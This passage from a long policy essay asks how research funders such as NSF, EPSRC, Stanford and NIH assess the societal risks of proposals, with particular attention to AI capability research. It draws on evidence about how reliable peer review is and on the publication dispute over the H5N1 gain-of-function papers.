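On 17 December 2025, the National Science Board published its commission's findings from the first review of the criteria since 2011 (Seger 2026, *National Science Board Commission Issues Report on NSF Merit Review Practices*). The Board judged both criteria appropriate and sufficient for finding proposals that advance NSF's mission, and wanted to keep them. It recommended refining their definitions, drawing reviewers from a wider range of industries and regions, and building the agency's portfolio of awards more deliberately around national priorities. It also recommended that NSF "pursue renaming" Broader Impacts as "Societal Benefits".

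The name change was meant to make the criterion clearer, since "Broader Impacts" is vague and staff found the criterion unclear. The Board also wanted to show taxpayers what they were getting for their money. *Merit review for a new era at NSF* (2025), the National Science Board's announcement of the report, stresses that funded research must benefit society, including by advancing competitiveness and national security.

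NSF had not adopted the name by the start of December 2026. In a briefing on 9 April, the National Science Board was still presenting its changes as proposals, and on 24 April the White House dismissed the Board's members without notice. In June, NSF published draft rules to replace its guide for applicants. NSF (2026) explained in July that it had built them from a December 2024 draft, a year older than the Board's report. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*, Cobb's (2026) summary of the main changes, does not mention a new name for the criterion.

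A revised draft was open for comment until 27 November, and NSF (2026) expects the new rules to take effect in early 2027. Until then the 2024 guide remains in force, with two supplements, and the agency's website still refers to Broader Impacts. In its *University of California System Comments on Draft NSF Guidance on Financial Assistance*, the UC Office of the President (2026) points out that a federal statute requires NSF to keep Intellectual Merit and Broader Impacts as the basis for evaluating proposals. NSF could perhaps use the new name informally, but replacing the old one might require an act of Congress.

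Two provisions in the draft rules could stop a harmful project. One concerns "dangerous gain of function" research, a category for risky biological experiments that would replace the broader "dual use research of concern". This category would not cover a new way of training language models. The other provision would require an "NSF leadership official" to approve funding recommendations, and that official could refuse a project for being dangerous. The University of California objects that the draft does not define the official's role or criteria, and fears decisions based on unpublished priorities. Because the agency's declared aims include competitiveness and AI-driven discovery, the extra approval seems at least as likely to favour AI capability research as to restrain it.

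Renaming the criterion "Societal Benefits" would change little formally, because NSF already asks only about potential benefit. But an impact can be good or bad, so a reviewer worried about a harm has some excuse for raising it under the present name. The new name would remove that excuse. A reviewer could still argue that a benefit should be net of any harm, and give a low score when the harm seemed larger. Even so, the lowest score would mean no benefit, as "unclassified" does in the REF, and colleagues could fairly answer that harm belonged elsewhere in the review. A 2022 law deals with risks to society separately.

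## Requiring applicants to state risks to society

Section 10343 of the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act requires NSF to make applicants address the ethical and societal implications of their research, including harm it might cause. A British research council tried something similar around 2009, and Stanford University began its own version in 2020. These earlier schemes give some evidence of what applicants write when a funder asks them about harm, and how a funder can use the answers.

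### The nanoscience risk register

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) is the UK's largest public funder of basic innovation research and spent about £800 million a year at the time. It ran its pilot within a call for proposals on nanoscience for carbon capture, the use of extremely small structures to trap carbon dioxide. According to a workshop summary (EPSRC, 2010), the call was at the intersection of nanoscience and geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate), two fields whose wider effects were very uncertain.

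Applicants had to submit a risk register, a list of the harmful effects that the research or its applications might have on health, the environment or society. For each entry, they estimated the risk and their uncertainty, and named the team member who would manage the risk. Peer reviewers assessed the register, and the funding panel considered it as a secondary criterion. A possible harm could therefore count openly against a proposal. Neither the REF's scale nor NSF's Broader Impacts criterion provides for this.

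Owen and Goldberg (2010), in *Responsible Innovation*, found that most entries in applicants' risk registers concerned the health of the researchers who would make and handle nanoparticles and build prototype devices. Applicants named few wider effects on the environment and no future effects on society.

Owen and Goldberg attribute this to how unpredictable innovation is. But unpredictability cannot fully explain it, because at least one societal risk was already well known. The Royal Society's 2009 report on geoengineering had discussed the worry that the promise of a technical remedy would weaken efforts to cut emissions. The form probably also discouraged applicants from listing societal risks, because nobody in a laboratory can take charge of a change in climate policy the way a chemist can manage exposure to nanoparticles. Applicants were also competing for money, so they had little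 reason to volunteer a problem they could not solve.

Some teams got around the difficulty by bringing in investigators from outside engineering and proposing to keep looking for possible consequences as the work went on, in some cases with public involvement. This approach suits research whose effects nobody can forecast at the start, and it might let a team change course in time. It helps the funding panel less, because the panel has to decide before any of those consequences can be seen.

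Delegates at the workshop from universities, research councils and industry agreed that the approach was moving in the right direction, but that it should apply to whole programmes rather than single projects. This seems sensible for AI too. A programme of fifty papers on cheaper training might visibly change the pace of the field, even though one such paper may not, and a funder can at least consider whether it wants to support the programme.

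In 2013 EPSRC moved from the register to a broader framework that asks researchers to anticipate, reflect, engage and act. The *Framework for responsible innovation* encourages partnerships with social scientists and ethicists and welcomes requests to fund such work. An impact case study submitted to the REF, *Governing science and technology responsibly*, claims that an early use of the framework led to the withdrawal of the UK's first field trial of a technology for reflecting sunlight away from the earth. The project's leader also gave other reasons, including a possible conflict of interest over a patent, so the framework may have been only part of the cause.

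Scoring has since returned in a different form. The University of Reading's *Ethics and Responsible Research* states that UK Research and Innovation, which now includes EPSRC, will score applicants' ethics and their approach to responsible research. This score measures how well a team handles these issues, not whether the project would do more good than harm.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

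American universities have institutional review boards (IRBs), committees that protect the people who take part in research. But under federal rules, these boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Many AI projects involve no human subjects in the legal sense, so the boards do not review them at all. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the Ethics and Society Review, a scheme their group at Stanford designed to fill this gap.

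The review depends on a partnership with one of the university's institutes, which awards grants for AI research. Applicants attach a statement of at least one page to their proposal, describing the project's risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how the project's design follows them. The organisers added this second part after early applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely.

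After its usual merit review, the institute forwards only the proposals it wants to fund to a faculty panel. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from the proposal's own field and another from a different discipline. The panel has included philosophers, sociologists, historians, doctors and computer scientists. Readers write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5. Applicants see the comments but not the ratings. The panel meets to discuss the proposals that worry its members most.

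The panel then passes some proposals straight away and questions the other applicants, sometimes more than once. It can recommend that the institute refuse the grant, but only as a last resort. The institute makes the final decision but releases no money until the process is complete.

In its first year, the review covered 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. The panel sent questions back to all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. This may mean that persuasion worked every time, or that the panel finds it hard to say no because it sees only proposals the institute already likes.

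One of the large projects planned AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whose data the system would learn from, whether the tutors would replace teachers, and whether the system might focus on pupils likely to stay and neglect those likely to drop out. The team agreed to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present, test it with diverse groups and work with experts on educational equity. These changes could plausibly reduce the harm while keeping most of the benefit.

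Another team wanted to train models on satellite and similar data for environmental uses. It admitted that authoritarian states might use the models for surveillance, but argued that such states could already collect the data they needed, so the project would add little to the danger. In effect, the team was claiming that q is low in the formula N = p·s − q·a. The panellists noticed that the argument depended on an assumption about which datasets a malicious user would prefer. They suggested gathering evidence on current surveillance, but let the proposal pass without requiring a reply.

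One risk of a third project, on sensing stress at work, was that oppressive employers or governments would use the sensor. The panel wanted specific safeguards. After a meeting, the researchers promised that every paper from the project would explain the design's privacy features and why they mattered. The panel accepted this, although a promise about papers would not bind a company that later built the sensor.

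### What applicants and panellists noticed

Bernstein and colleagues sorted the issues in the 35 seed-grant reviews into 14 themes. The table lists some of these themes, with the number of proposals where applicants raised each one in their statements, followed by the number where panellists raised it in their comments.

| Theme | Applicants | Panellists |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
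| Involving affected people in design and use | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use by malicious actors | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general, such as job losses | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |
| Errors by the tool or its user | 2 | 4 |
| Privacy in general | 4 | 1 |

As in the nanoscience pilot, applicants often wrote about risks within the study. Fourteen statements discussed matters that an IRB should handle, such as consent or injury to participants. But the Stanford applicants wrote much more about society than the nanoscientists had, perhaps because the instructions named three groups to consider and gave examples. For 26 of the 35 projects, at least one panellist raised an issue that the applicants had not mentioned.

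None of the 14 themes concerns faster progress in AI generally. An applicant could have raised it under dual use or harm to society, but the study's examples of those are mass surveillance and job losses. The panel may have received no proposal that made this concern pressing. Still, the result suggests that a broad question about harm does not reliably bring up the harm that matters most for the net safety effect.

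### Changing projects without scoring them

Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed-grant projects answered a survey. Of those who replied, 58 per cent said the review had influenced the design of their project, rising to 67 per cent among those who had to answer the panel's questions. But only four of the 16 researchers interviewed could identify a concrete change, and two of those described a significant one. One engineering team was thinking of making privacy its main research question. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to affect their work later.

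These are self-reports from researchers whose projects the institute had already chosen to fund. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure attitudes beforehand, and that a few participants had applied partly because of the ethics review. A change in design also does not show that a project became less harmful. In the survey, 73 per cent agreed that the review had made public criticism of their project less likely, which is useful to a researcher but does not necessarily protect the public.

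The review aims to find reasonable ways of reducing a project's risks. Its panel considers those risks in the context of possible benefits, but does not try to decide whether the project is good on balance. The rating from 1 to 5 records only how concerned a reader is. A medical project that could save thousands of lives but raises hard questions about privacy might receive a 5, while a pointless but harmless project might receive a 1. When the panel supported all 41 proposals, it was judging that their plans for mitigation were adequate, not that their total effect would be positive.

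Some participants wanted more from the review. A medical researcher complained that it had not helped the team decide "whether the positives outweigh the negatives", and said the hard part was knowing how important a particular concern was. A funder would face a similar question with capability research.

Mitigation also works best when a project can remove the harm without losing the benefit. The tutoring team could do that by designing for a classroom with a teacher. The hypothetical team that wants to halve the cost of training a language model can't do the same, because the saving that helps a hospital also helps a reckless developer. The team could delay releasing its code or give safety researchers early access. Either step might reduce the acceleration, but a delay would also hold back the hospital, and someone would still have to judge whether the remaining effect was worth funding.

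### Section 10343

Congress went further than either scheme by legislating for a whole agency, NSF. In section 10343 of *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, it gives its view that some research has implications that "might be apparent as early as the basic research stage". It gave NSF's director 24 months from 9 August 2022 to revise the proposal instructions to require applicants to include ethical and societal considerations where these apply. The director must evaluate these considerations, taking account of any relevant comments from peer reviewers, and factor them into funding decisions "as deemed necessary by the Director".

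The section is less strict about what applicants actually write. It says that they "may include, as appropriate":

- any readily foreseeable or quantifiable risks to society, or an assertion that no readily foreseeable ethical, social, safety or security implications are apparent;
- technical or social ways of reducing the risks, with a plan for carrying them out where appropriate;
- partnerships that could reduce harm and increase the benefits.

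The description of risk is broad enough to cover research that could enable products or technologies that cause significant societal harm, intended or not. It fits AI capability research better than anything in the REF or the Broader Impacts criterion, because the harm from such research may come from a later system that somebody else builds.

Allowing applicants to assert that no risk is foreseeable could greatly weaken the requirement. The invented training team could write candidly that its method might help careless developers build more powerful models sooner, while a rival team with a similar method could write one sentence saying it foresees no risk. The section does not require evidence for that assertion, although the director could reject it. Much would depend on the meaning of "readily foreseeable", and the section requires NSF to prepare clear guidance on this after consulting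 outsiders. Some AI researchers consider a small chance of a catastrophe in ten years' time foreseeable, and others consider it mere speculation, so the guidance could settle most of the difficult AI cases before any reviewer saw them.

Two further provisions resemble parts of the earlier schemes. NSF must encourage grant holders to update their statements of risks and benefits in their annual reports, which would help with effects that become visible only during the work. It must also fund research on the societal implications of the projects it supports and on ways to reduce foreseeable risks.

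The section had supporters inside and outside Congress. *Making the Most of the “Ethical and Societal Considerations”*, in Issues in Science and Technology, presents it as a way to direct NSF's research towards society's problems. In *CHIPS and Science Opens a Door for Society*, in the same magazine, a member of Congress who helped pass the act argues that public investment in science should be socially and ethically responsible for all Americans.

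### Whether the rule was in force by late 2026

The deadline passed on 9 August 2024 without new instructions. Eighteen days later, NSF published its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024) in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. NSF asked seven questions, including how to balance risks against potential benefits, how to change the instructions and merit review, and what difficulties this might cause. It later moved the closing date from 15 November to 13 December.

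The requirement was almost certainly not yet in force at the start of December 2026. NSF still uses its 2024 guide, which took effect three months before the agency asked the public how to write such a requirement, and the guide's two supplements do not seem to add one. The first supplement is in NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), which implements other sections of the same act, on Confucius Institutes, foreign funding and research security training, and does not mention section 10343. NEOMED's *NSF proposal and award policies and procedures update* (2026), a university's summary of the second supplement, from January 2026, describes changes to public access and project reporting.

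COGR, an association of more than 220 research universities and institutes, commented in detail on NSF's December 2024 draft of a new edition of the guide. COGR's *Response for Comment Request* (2025) discusses even the NSF logo on laboratory equipment but does not mention a requirement to state societal risks. This is weak evidence that the draft contained no such requirement, since universities would probably have commented on it. The 2026 draft rules developed from that text, so they may lack the requirement too.

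Some of the delay came from elsewhere in government. In December 2025 NSF postponed the new edition so that it could match forthcoming federal rules on grants. It has since dropped that plan, at least for now, according to van Deelen (2026), in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*. The revised draft published for comment on 28 October had already removed the alignment, as FASEB's *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology* (2026) pointed out on 24 November. The replacement guide was still a draft at that point. But the postponement cannot explain the whole delay, because NSF announced at the time that it would keep using supplements to implement statutes, and it did so for other parts of the act.

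### Whether applicants can foresee misuse

FASEB, a federation of 21 scientific societies, also responded to the 2024 request. *FASEB Responds to RFI on Implementing CHIPS and Science Act* (Seger, 2024) reports that the federation answered three of the seven questions and pointed to strategies already used by the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. The education researchers' association, AERA (2024), also submitted comments. Building on existing procedures would save work, but ordinary ethics review would not be enough, because IRBs must disregard long-range effects.

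The law requires applicants to state only readily foreseeable risks, which weakens the more basic objection that nobody can predict the misuse of basic research. Officials did fail badly to foresee how Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on radar would be used, and the empty societal entries in the nanoscience registers might seem to confirm the objection. Still, applicants can recognise a kind of use without predicting a particular one. The induction-heads researchers could hardly have named H3 in a proposal, but they could have said that a better understanding of transformers might help somebody design a more capable model.

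The Stanford results offer modest support for this reply, since panellists found issues that applicants had missed in about three quarters of the seed-grant projects. Nobody has checked how many of those issues led to harm, so the results show only that outside readers can identify additional risks. A longer list of risks is more useful for changing a project's design than for deciding whether to fund it, because almost any general method in AI could be listed as helping somebody build something dangerous. To distinguish between proposals, reviewers would also need some idea of how likely and how large each effect was, and neither scheme produced evidence that they can judge that.

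### Who should do the reviewing

A panel of machine learning specialists may know very little about surveillance, labour markets or arms races. EPSRC's delegates recognised this problem and called for training and more consistent peer review. NSF staff are already unsure how to assess Broader Impacts, and having to assess a second societal question would make their work harder.

A separate review avoids some of this. Stanford's panelists do not have to weigh a proposal's scientific quality against its dangers, and they can include people who would not sit on a computer science panel. Section 10343 appears to allow a separate review, because it makes the director responsible for the evaluation and treats peer reviewers' comments as only one source of advice.

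The arrangement would take NSF a lot of work, but a separate panel could read only the proposals that NSF wanted to fund, which would be about 8,300 a year instead of 43,000. If two people read each one, that would be 16,600 readings a year. At Stanford, 16 of the 41 teams had to answer questions, and the same proportion at NSF would mean about 3,200 exchanges a year. NSF could reduce these numbers by limiting the full review to certain fields, but it would need a sound way of choosing them.

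A panel that read only the successful proposals would also never see a safer project that had narrowly missed the merit cut-off, so it could not recommend funding that project instead. It could improve or block a project but could not shift money from riskier to safer research, as differential technology development requires. Recruiting people from more disciplines also does not guarantee the right expertise. A philosopher and a sociologist may spot an unfair dataset that an engineer overlooked, but be no better than the engineer at judging how much a new training method would speed up dangerous AI.

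### Whether researchers would avoid risky work

Applicants might also respond to a question about harm by choosing safer topics. EPSRC's delegates wanted the approach to support "high adventure science" and not hinder it. This objection is strongest when a funder confuses research that is likely to fail with research that is likely to harm society. An experiment that will probably fail may still be worth funding, and a statement about societal harm should not count against it. The requirement is meant to discourage projects that are likely to hurt people.

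At Stanford, every researcher who answered the survey was willing to go through the review again. Everyone the panel had questioned would do so voluntarily, but 37 per cent of the others would do so only if it were compulsory. The survey went only to applicants whom the institute wanted to fund, so it missed anyone who had chosen not to apply. The results are some evidence that researchers find the process bearable, but they do not show whether it affects which topics researchers choose.

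Researchers may also continue with a risky topic but leave the risks out of their statements. If a panel marks proposals down for the risks they state, applicants who are candid will lose to those who claim to foresee none. Stanford reduces this penalty by completing the merit review first and by asking applicants for a plan for handling the risks instead of scoring them. NSF could do the same, and could let reviewers add risks that an applicant had left out, so that applicants would gain nothing by omitting them. Funders who ask for the statement with the proposal at least have time to act on it, whereas AI conferences have asked for similar statements about research that is already complete.

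## How well NIH reviewers agree and predict results

Few funders publish evidence on how good their reviewers' judgements are. The best evidence concerns medical research at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Researchers have given the same applications to several panels to see whether the panels agree, and have followed more than 100,000 grants to see whether those with the best scores produced the most.

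### How NIH scores an application

Panels of scientists called study sections review the applications. Up to three members read each application closely and give it initial scores, and the panel drops roughly the weaker half without discussion. It discusses the rest at a meeting, and every member then privately scores each one from 1 to 9, where 1 is best. The average, multiplied by ten, is the overall impact score. For its standard research grant, the R01, NIH also calculates a percentile that ranks the application against others from the same study section. Lower is again better, so an application at the 10th percentile is among the best tenth.

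In the years the main studies cover, NIH's institutes mostly funded applications in percentile order until the money ran out. *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide from NIH's infectious disease institute (NIAID), still calls the overall impact score the main basis for a funding decision.

NIH's simplified framework groups its five older review criteria into three factors. It applies to most research project applications due on or after 25 January 2025. The table shows the factors with the questions from Edge for Scholars' *Simplified Review Reviewer Guide to Evaluating Applications* (2025).

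| Factor | Question | Older criteria | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of the research | Should it be done? | Significance, innovation | 1 to 9 |
| Rigor and feasibility | Can it be done well? | Approach | 1 to 9 |
| Expertise and resources | Are the expertise and resources in place to do it? | Investigators, environment | Sufficient or not |

NIH reviewers no longer score the investigators and their institution, partly because reputation was distorting the scores. Reviewers had been lenient with well-known applicants and given unknown ones extra scrutiny, according to the University of Kentucky's *NIH Simplified Review Framework*.

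NIH's instructions define "impact" as the likelihood that a project will have a strong and lasting influence on its research field. This is almost the reverse of the REF's definition, which excludes effects on academic research. NIH's definition also covers only the size of the influence, so a training method that every AI laboratory adopted would have outstanding impact whether it made AI safer or more dangerous.

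Reviewers answer the question "Should it be done?" by judging a project's significance and innovation, not its potential harm. The worst score, 9, means "poor", so a reviewer who thought a project dangerous would have to give it the same score as a trivial one. Some physical dangers are checked separately. Reviewers consider biohazards under the second factor, and NIH staff have taken over the check on select agents, a regulated list of pathogens and toxins, according to CAIRIBU's *NIH Simplified Review Framework* (2025). Dangerous pathogen research also has a separate review.

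### Whether reviewers agree

Elizabeth Pier and colleagues tested agreement by running simulated study sections. They couldn't study real ones because the records are closed to researchers, according to a news release from their university, UW–Madison. They recruited 43 reviewers to rate and critique the same group of 25 real NIH applications, following NIH's procedures.

The NIH reviewers did not agree about the quality of the applications, either in their scores or in their written comments. Scores from different reviewers were no more alike for the same application than for different applications. The reviewers also disagreed on how to turn strengths and weaknesses into a score, so two people who saw the same faults could still score an application differently.

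Real panels discuss applications before they vote, which might help reviewers agree. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured the effect of discussion with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They treat an alpha of 0.8 as reliable and 0.67 as the minimum for a tentative conclusion.

| Scores compared | Alpha |
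|---|---|
| Individual reviewers | 0.084 |
| Members of the same panel after discussion | 0.665 |
| Different panels after discussion | −0.052 |

Discussion greatly increased agreement within panels but not between them. Each panel seems to have formed its own opinion rather than identified merits that any competent panel would have noticed. An applicant who saw one panel's nearly unanimous verdict would not know that another panel was just as united behind the opposite verdict.

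The simulation was small, and its applications were all fairly strong, since NIH had funded every one of them, some only after revision. In a larger experiment that included weaker work, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 R01 applications, half of which NIH had funded. Agreement was low on every part of NIH's official rubric. For overall impact, the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of about 0.2. By the Spearman–Brown formula used earlier for the Broader Impacts rubric, a single reviewer's score would have a reliability of about 0.08, and an application would need about 12 reviewers to reach 0.5.

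As at NSF, some of this disagreement may be useful, for instance when a statistician and a surgeon notice different things, but NIH loses that information when it averages reviewers' scores.

### Whether scores predict results

Reviewers can disagree a lot and still pick better projects on average. Nintil's *Grant peer review*, a survey of this literature, begins its case for peer review with a 2015 study by the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha, which has by far the largest sample. Li and Agha followed 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. For each grant, they counted the publications that acknowledged it within five years, the citations those publications received by 2013, and the patents that acknowledged the grant or cited its publications.

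A simple correlation would not show that reviewers had learned anything from the proposals, because they could do well just by favouring famous people. Li and Agha therefore compared grants that the same study section had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for the applicant's earlier publications, citations, grants, degrees, experience and institution. The typical spread of scores in the sample (one standard deviation) was about ten percentile points. A score worse by that amount went with:

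- 7 per cent fewer publications and 15 per cent fewer citations;
- 19 per cent fewer papers among the most cited 1 per cent of their year, and 22 per cent fewer among the top 0.1 per cent;
- 14 per cent fewer patents.

The economist Lars Lefgren told Science News, in *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, that the result suggests reviewers "do on average have a clue". Reviewers were good at spotting the best work, but once Li and Agha had adjusted for the applicant's record, better scores did not predict fewer papers of little influence. About 1 per cent of the grants had percentiles worse than 50, and officials must have funded these despite the panel's view. These grants did better than their scores suggested, so the officials' judgement helped in these rare cases.

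Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better, because NIH now funds few applications outside that range. Unlike the earlier analysis, they found that the scores predicted the productivity of these grants poorly. They also cite a statistical study of 18,959 applications in which reviewer bias may have affected as many as a quarter of funding decisions.

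### Why the studies seem to disagree

Most of the conflict disappears when the effect is compared with the spread of results. Grants in Li and Agha's sample had a median of 116 citations, a mean of 291 and a standard deviation of 574. At every score level, a few grants received far more citations than most. A 15 per cent difference in the average is easy to detect across 137,215 grants, but it is little help in predicting which of two grants will be cited more.

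A rough calculation shows how little. Li and Agha's estimate implies that expected citations fall by about 1.6 per cent for each percentile point. Suppose that the logarithm of a grant's citations follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The published figures then put σ at about 1.3, and the chance that the better-scored of two grants receives more citations is

P = Φ(0.0158d / (σ√2))

where d is the gap between them in percentile points and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability.

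| Gap in percentile points | Expected shortfall in citations for the worse-scored grant | Chance that the better-scored grant gets more citations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 52% |
| 10 | 15% | 53% |
| 20 | 27% | 57% |
| 40 | 47% | 63% |

These figures are approximate. Some of the spread comes from differences in field and age that a panel never has to judge, and Li and Agha found a steeper relationship among the very best scores. But the figures show why it is harder to tell grants apart when their scores fall within a narrow range. Fang and colleagues looked only at grants within 20 points of each other, where even the largest gap gives odds not much better than a coin toss. Li and Agha also included the weaker grants that NIH could afford in years when it had more money.

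The same restriction affects Pier's results. If 25 applications are nearly equal in quality, most of the variation in their scores must come from the reviewers, and agreement will be low even if the reviewers are competent. This doesn't fully explain the low agreement, because the experiment with 412 scientists included unfunded applications and still found it. The percentiles in the other two studies also came from the votes of whole panels, whereas Pier and colleagues compared individual reviewers. Averaging removes some of the noise, so a panel's score can be slightly informative even when its members' scores hardly agree.

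None of this shows how the rejected applications would have done with funding. Li and Agha deliberately left them out because a project without money will usually produce less, whatever its merits. Citations are also an imperfect measure of medical value, and Li and Agha say they would ideally have linked grants to health and survival.

### Two tests from AI research

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has twice tested its reviewers by sending a sample of submitted papers to two independent committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26 per cent. Each committee accepted under a quarter of the papers, so two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on only about 35 per cent. Each committee rejected more than half the papers that the other accepted. When the conference repeated the test with 882 papers in 2021, the committees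 disagreed on 23 per cent, and a second committee would again have changed about half the list of accepted papers.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the review process for the 2014 NeurIPS conference, later checked how often other researchers had cited the papers. Reviewers' scores correlated with later citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, but not among accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but not good ones, which is nearly the opposite of what Li and Agha found at NIH. The difference may come from the sample, since the NIH figures exclude rejected work. The NeurIPS reviewers also had an easier task in one respect, because they could read the finished results.

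The second test is closer to a funder's problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research as experienced researchers do, which first required measuring how much the researchers agreed with each other. An AI model wrote 135 short proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

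When researchers first scored the proposals independently, they agreed on which of two was better only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. To build a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where one researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. On the remaining 92 pairs, other researchers' scores matched the confident researcher's choice an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched it 60 per cent of the time, and the other models were close to chance.

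The 77 per cent therefore describes selected pairs in which somebody saw a clear difference. A funder also has to decide about the other pairs, and for ordinary pairs the 53 per cent figure is more relevant. The 77 per cent estimate is also fragile. It ranged from 70 to 82 per cent depending on which surplus pairs Baig and colleagues randomly dropped, and a single researcher supplied about 40 per cent of the final labels.

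After discussion, agreement with researchers from the other pair rose from 59 to 68 per cent among strongly confident judgements, but fell from 53 to 49 per cent across all judgements. Like the NIH panels, the pairs did not generally move towards what an independent pair would say. A commenter on the forum post announcing *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes to read and discuss each proposal. More time might well have helped, since misreading caused 17 per cent of the disagreements that came up in discussion.

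The models' scores are uncertain too. With only 92 pairs, luck alone can move a score by about ten points in either direction, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance.

Models do much better when an experiment can settle the question. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight research problems with measurable results and scored them on how efficiently they chose and interpreted experiments. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, reached the expert baseline with less than half the computing power. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split in political economy, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published but mostly failed to choose better questions. The models were better at answering NIH's question "Can it be done well?" than its question "Should it be done?"

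### From quality to sign

All these studies concern quality or scientific output. Reviewers were not asked whether a project would leave the world better or worse off, so the studies don't directly measure how well they would judge that. Even the TASTE rubric, which asked for research that would help advanced AI "go well", used a scale on which 1 meant a typical machine-written idea and 5 meant the level of an experienced researcher. It had no separate score for a proposal that would mainly speed up dangerous systems.

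Whether a project's impact will be positive or negative is probably harder to judge than its quality, partly because reviewers get less feedback. A biologist who reviews grants for twenty years will see which kinds of project lead to influential papers and can adjust. A reviewer who approves a project because it seems likely to reduce the danger from AI may never learn whether it did. The relevant effects also come later and depend on people outside the field, as the designers of H3 were outside the induction-heads project.

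Baig and colleagues attribute 23 per cent of the disagreement in TASTE to different expectations about facts, such as how a technique will generalise or how future AI systems will behave, and another 21 per cent to different weightings of importance, tractability and novelty. More careful reading would not resolve either kind of disagreement, and both would matter more if reviewers also had to decide whether faster AI progress was harmful.

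There is a statistical problem as well. In the formula N = p·s − q·a, the sign depends on a difference between two quantities, and differences are less reliable than the estimates that go into them. Suppose a panel scores a project's contributions to safety and to dangerous capability separately. If both scores have reliability r and the same spread, their errors are independent, and the two scores correlate by c, the reliability of the difference is

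(r − c) / (1 − c)

If ratings of each effect have a reliability of r = 0.6 and a correlation of c = 0.4, the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.33. A positive correlation is likely in AI, because an influential method tends to affect both safety and capability. Reviewers could therefore judge each effect fairly well and still be poor at judging which was larger.

Reviewers may be better at judging whether research has a positive or negative impact than the NIH results suggest. NIH reviewers seem to do worst on applications of similar quality, and research proposals may differ more in the sign of their impact than funded grants differ in merit. Reviewers might agree quite easily about a tool that only detects software flaws, or an experiment intended to make a virus spread between people. They would have the most trouble with general methods and with safety research that also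 advances capabilities, where a funder of AI research most needs their advice.

Mistakes also have different consequences. A funder with thousands of good applications loses little by following a weak signal, since a project it chooses wrongly is usually still worth having, and small gains add up over many grants. When the funder is judging whether a project's impact is positive or negative, a wrong choice can mean funding harmful work. Scores as noisy as NIH's might still help a funder rank projects it already believes are beneficial, but they would be weak evidence that those projects are beneficial.

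## Dangerous pathogen research: decisions by funders and journals

Research on dangerous pathogens is the field where funders and journals have most directly had to decide whether a project does more harm than good. In the disputed work, called gain-of-function research, scientists alter a virus or other pathogen so that it gains a property such as spreading more easily. They aim to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic and to prepare vaccines. Critics fear that an altered pathogen could escape from a laboratory, or that somebody could copy the work to cause an outbreak. The work is therefore dual-use research, meaning that its results can be used for good or harm.

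### The two H5N1 papers

In the autumn of 2011, two groups submitted papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that is often fatal to people but seldom passes between them. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent his to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his to *Nature*. Both reported altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a stand-in for people. NIH had funded the research, as its director, Francis Collins (2012), said in a public statement. The argument over the experiments' dangers began long after NIH had decided to pay for them.

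The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the US government, reviewed both papers. Its members thought the main finding was important because scientists had not known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. But they thought the details would help others make such a virus, so they recommended publishing the papers without those details. According to a Nature News report excerpted in SEJ's *US Biosecurity Board Revises Stance on Mutant-Flu Studies* (2012), they also feared that full publication would draw more laboratories into the work and make an accidental release more likely.

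Redaction was meant to keep most of the benefit and remove most of the harm, but it was hard to carry out. Some health officials would have needed the missing details, and there was no system for giving the details only to them. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that, under a 1985 presidential directive, the government also had no legal way to restrict basic research without classifying it, unless export controls applied. Classification was impractical for work already done in an open laboratory.

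In February 2012 the researchers presented unpublished data at a meeting held by the World Health Organization, which then advised full publication. The researchers revised their papers, and NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. Board members questioned the researchers, consulted flu and security experts, and received a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. The board also voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision.

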